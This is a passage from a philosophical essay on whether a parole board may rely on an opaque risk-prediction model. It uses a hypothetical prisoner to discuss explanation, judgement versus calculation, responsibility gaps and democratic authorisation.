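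This shows that an institution can reasonably rely on a source it doesn't understand. But a reason for trusting a source is different from a reason about Mr Hale. The board might write to him that it used a model whose scores have been accurate. All he could do then is dispute the model's accuracy, which would be difficult from prison. If the board instead wrote that his risk is high because he dropped out of a course on controlling violence and has nowhere to live, he could respond by finishing the course and finding a room.

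Lange also sees human opacity as different from machine opacity, because human experts share a framework with their colleagues, who can partly reconstruct their reasoning. A second psychologist could interview Mr Hale and suggest what had worried the first. But in another respect the model is easier to question, because the board can test how different facts would change the score, as a credit agency could for Mr Lang. If finishing the course would lower Mr Hale's score to 18%, the board can tell him so. He would then know what is keeping him from release, although this would not prove that the course makes men less violent.

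The reason nobody understands a model also matters. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, draws on Kirsten Martin's work on accountability for algorithms. Some algorithms are hard to inspect because they are complex, and others because their owners keep them secret. Institutions may also be reluctant to stop and examine a system they depend on. The comparison with human intuition excuses a lack of explanation only when the cause is complexity, since a parole board would not keep consulting a psychologist who knew her reasons but withheld them for commercial reasons.

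The comparison also does not excuse a board that chooses an opaque model when a simple checklist would predict almost as well. If the opaque model is much more accurate, the board has a case for using it, since refusing would mean keeping more men in prison who are harmless or releasing more who are dangerous. But a board that relies only on the score has given Mr Hale a reason to trust the model without explaining why someone with his history should stay in prison.

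### Whether calculation can replace judgement

A full explanation of the score would not satisfy Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), who distinguish judgement from reckoning in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. Reckoning, a term they take from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, means processing data by calculation and rules. Judgement means deciding what would be right in a particular situation, and it requires imagination, reflection and empathy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they write, some governments kept questioning their data and weighing the social harms of restrictions, while others let figures such as the infection's rate of spread determine what they did.

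Applied to Mr Hale, their argument has four steps:

1. To decide well, the board has to work out which values are at stake in his case and what they require.
2. Reckoning takes its values as already fixed and treats its data as correct representations of the facts.
3. Reckoning therefore cannot do the board's work.
4. Institutions that rely on reckoning come to mistake it for judgement, and may eventually let it take over.

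The last step is a prediction about institutions, so it needs evidence. Moser and colleagues expect the change because judgement can include calculation, but calculation excludes judgement. People have to restate a moral question in a form a computer can process, and they may then forget what they left out.

Moser and colleagues anticipate the reply that the board can treat the model as a tool, taking its facts from the score and supplying the values itself. They call this "naïve and myopic". They deny that facts can be separated from values, and they argue that people who think they control a technology often change to suit it. Users of fitness trackers start to think of health as a set of numbers. Children who talked to voice assistants picked up a commanding tone that their parents found rude. These examples show that technology can affect habits and ideas, but not that it replaces judgement.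 Virginia's judges still used their own judgement when they set aside young offenders' high scores.

The threshold shows how far the reply works. By the formula used for Ms Reed's benefit claim, a threshold of 20% implies that keeping a harmless man in prison is one quarter as bad as releasing a man who goes on to commit a serious violent offence. If the board thought it one third as bad, the threshold would be 25% and Mr Hale would go home.

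If the screen shows only "high risk", the board can't see that choice, just as Ms Reed's panel couldn't. If it shows 24% and the members debate how much another two years in prison would harm Mr Hale, they make that judgement themselves.

Some values would still be built into the figure. Somebody decided that the model should predict serious violence over three years. If they had chosen to predict any new conviction over ten years, Mr Hale's figure might have been 55%, although nothing about him would be different. The board cannot correct a prediction of the wrong thing by moving the threshold, but it can ask what the figure measures and whether that is what it cares about. The reply therefore works only if the people who use the score know which choices went into it.

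Moser and colleagues would probably still object to the threshold itself. They quote the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that "the standard of valuation is formed in the process of practical judgment". On this view, a board that settles on 20% before it has met Mr Hale is not judging his case. That seems too strict for an institution that has to decide thousands of cases. With a fixed threshold, prisoners know what standard they must meet, and charming ones find it harder to get special treatment. The board can preserve most of what Moser and colleagues value if its members are allowed to depart from the threshold and are willing to do so.

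Software has also changed since their essay, which describes systems that classify data or pursue a goal set in advance. Given Mr Hale's file, a current language model can produce considerations that nobody listed beforehand, such as what his release would mean for the shopkeeper he robbed, and reasons to doubt that the board is asking the right question. So the claim that software can handle only predefined values is out of date. But judgement may also require someone who has to defend the decision and live with having made it. If so, a model that reasons well about Mr Hale still does not judge him, and the objection becomes one about responsibility.

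### When no member made the inference

Suppose researchers later discover that the model overestimated the risk posed by everyone who had spent time in one prison, because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. Mr Hale's score should have been 12%, and he has spent two extra years in prison. The developers had tested the model carefully, the officer had reported the score correctly, and the board had followed its policy. None of them had personally inferred that he was dangerous.

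In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. They are therefore not responsible for it.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
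5. So nobody is, which leaves what Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) thinks responsibility gaps are possible but doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. If a tiger escapes, we hold its keeper responsible precisely because he kept an animal whose behavior he couldn't predict.

Similar gaps in responsibility existed before AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were very poor, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that we should hold companies responsible as well as the people in them. List asks whether we could hold AI systems responsible too.

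List compares organised groups with AI systems because both can be agents without being individual humans. In his account, an agent has some representation of how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A company can meet these conditions, and so can some AI systems. He suggests that an organised group is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics.

| | Organised group | Autonomous AI system |
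|---|---|---|
| What it runs on | People and their procedures | Computers |
| Its link to people | They are its members | They usually design it and put it into operation |
| Who shares responsibility for its actions | Those who knowingly carry them out, authorise them or design the organisation | Those who knowingly operate, authorise or design the system |
| How it could answer for itself | Through procedures for making and acting on moral judgements | Through a capacity for moral reasoning, if engineers can build one |

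List considers an entity fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. We can then give it reasons against its actions and expect reasons in return. He thinks that many organisations already meet these conditions and that AI systems could in principle.

The parole model is not a serious candidate for responsibility. List is concerned with systems that act fairly autonomously, and he allows that weaker ones may be better regarded as advanced tools. The board is an organised group that can consider whether a refusal is fair and decide otherwise. It matters little that no member made the inference, since even without AI, boards can reach conclusions that no member personally accepts.

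The case for holding the board responsible is weakest on access to information, because the board could not have known about the flaw. This partly excuses it, but it chose to rely on a score that it couldn't examine. List wants to stop organisations from escaping liability by handing risky decisions to AI systems and pleading that "the algorithm did it". He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Another option is strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault.

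Ferreira instead treats people and their algorithm as a single group and holds the group responsible for what they produce together. This works well when the people can correct the software. In Ferreira's example, the early language model GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns with four horns, a mistake that any English speaker would spot. But nobody on the parole board could have spotted the error in Mr Hale's score. Ferreira reports Martin's view that responsibility passes to users when they can see and correct an algorithm's errors, but otherwise stays with its developers. The developers would then answer for the flaw, and the board would answer for having adopted the model.

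There may still be nobody who deserves blame for the two years, as with human mistakes that no one could have foreseen. But the board can tell Mr Hale what went wrong, rehear his case, arrange compensation and look for other prisoners with the same problem, all without finding a person who made the inference. It would be worse if nobody had a duty to correct the error, but a legislature can assign that duty before the board uses its first score.

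### Whether the public has authorised the score

A board that answers for its mistakes may still lack the right to decide in this way. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI system called Landru that writes better laws than politicians do and responds more closely to what people want. The citizens vote to let it make all policy. Slater thinks they have lost something important, even if they like every law, because a community governs itself only if it authorises the important decisions that shape its life. It can't authorise a decision if it knows nothing about the decision or the reasons for it, so the people no longer govern themselves if an opaque system makes the decisions.

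Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without being asked. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. He extends the point to courts that use sentencing algorithms. If nobody in the court knowingly authorised a decision, it is doubtful whether the decision is the court's.

The natural reply is that communities authorise institutions and procedures, not individual decisions such as Mr Hale's. A legislature could authorise the parole board to use a risk model, just as it can authorise police to use breath tests that few legislators could explain. Slater allows for this. He does not require a vote on every detail, but he wants the public to have a regular say and access to the reasons for policies. Not everyone needs to understand a system, as long as some people can understand it and explain it to others.

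The important question is then what the legislature has to approve. If it votes for "modern risk assessment", it has not clearly agreed that keeping a harmless man in prison is one quarter as bad as releasing a violent one. If the supplier chose the threshold, a private firm has made that trade-off for the public. The legislature could approve the trade-off, stated in those words, and review it every few years.

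Lazar makes a similar point about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but its authority comes from the company's decision to create it. Lazar argues that the authority to govern people has to come from the community subject to that power, through democratic procedures.

Lazar also shows why authority matters even when nobody gives an order. He imagines a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its inhabitants never have to obey a law, but they can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Parole software could have similar power. If it scheduled hearings only for prisoners who scored below 20%, Mr Hale would not get a hearing, so the board would never refuse him parole and he might have no decision to appeal.

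In many countries prisoners can't vote, so democratic approval gives no say to the people a parole score affects most. Lazar's other requirements matter more to them, especially that people can contest decisions against them and hold the decision-makers to account. For Mr Hale, that means a hearing where he can see the data behind his score and tell the board about his stroke.
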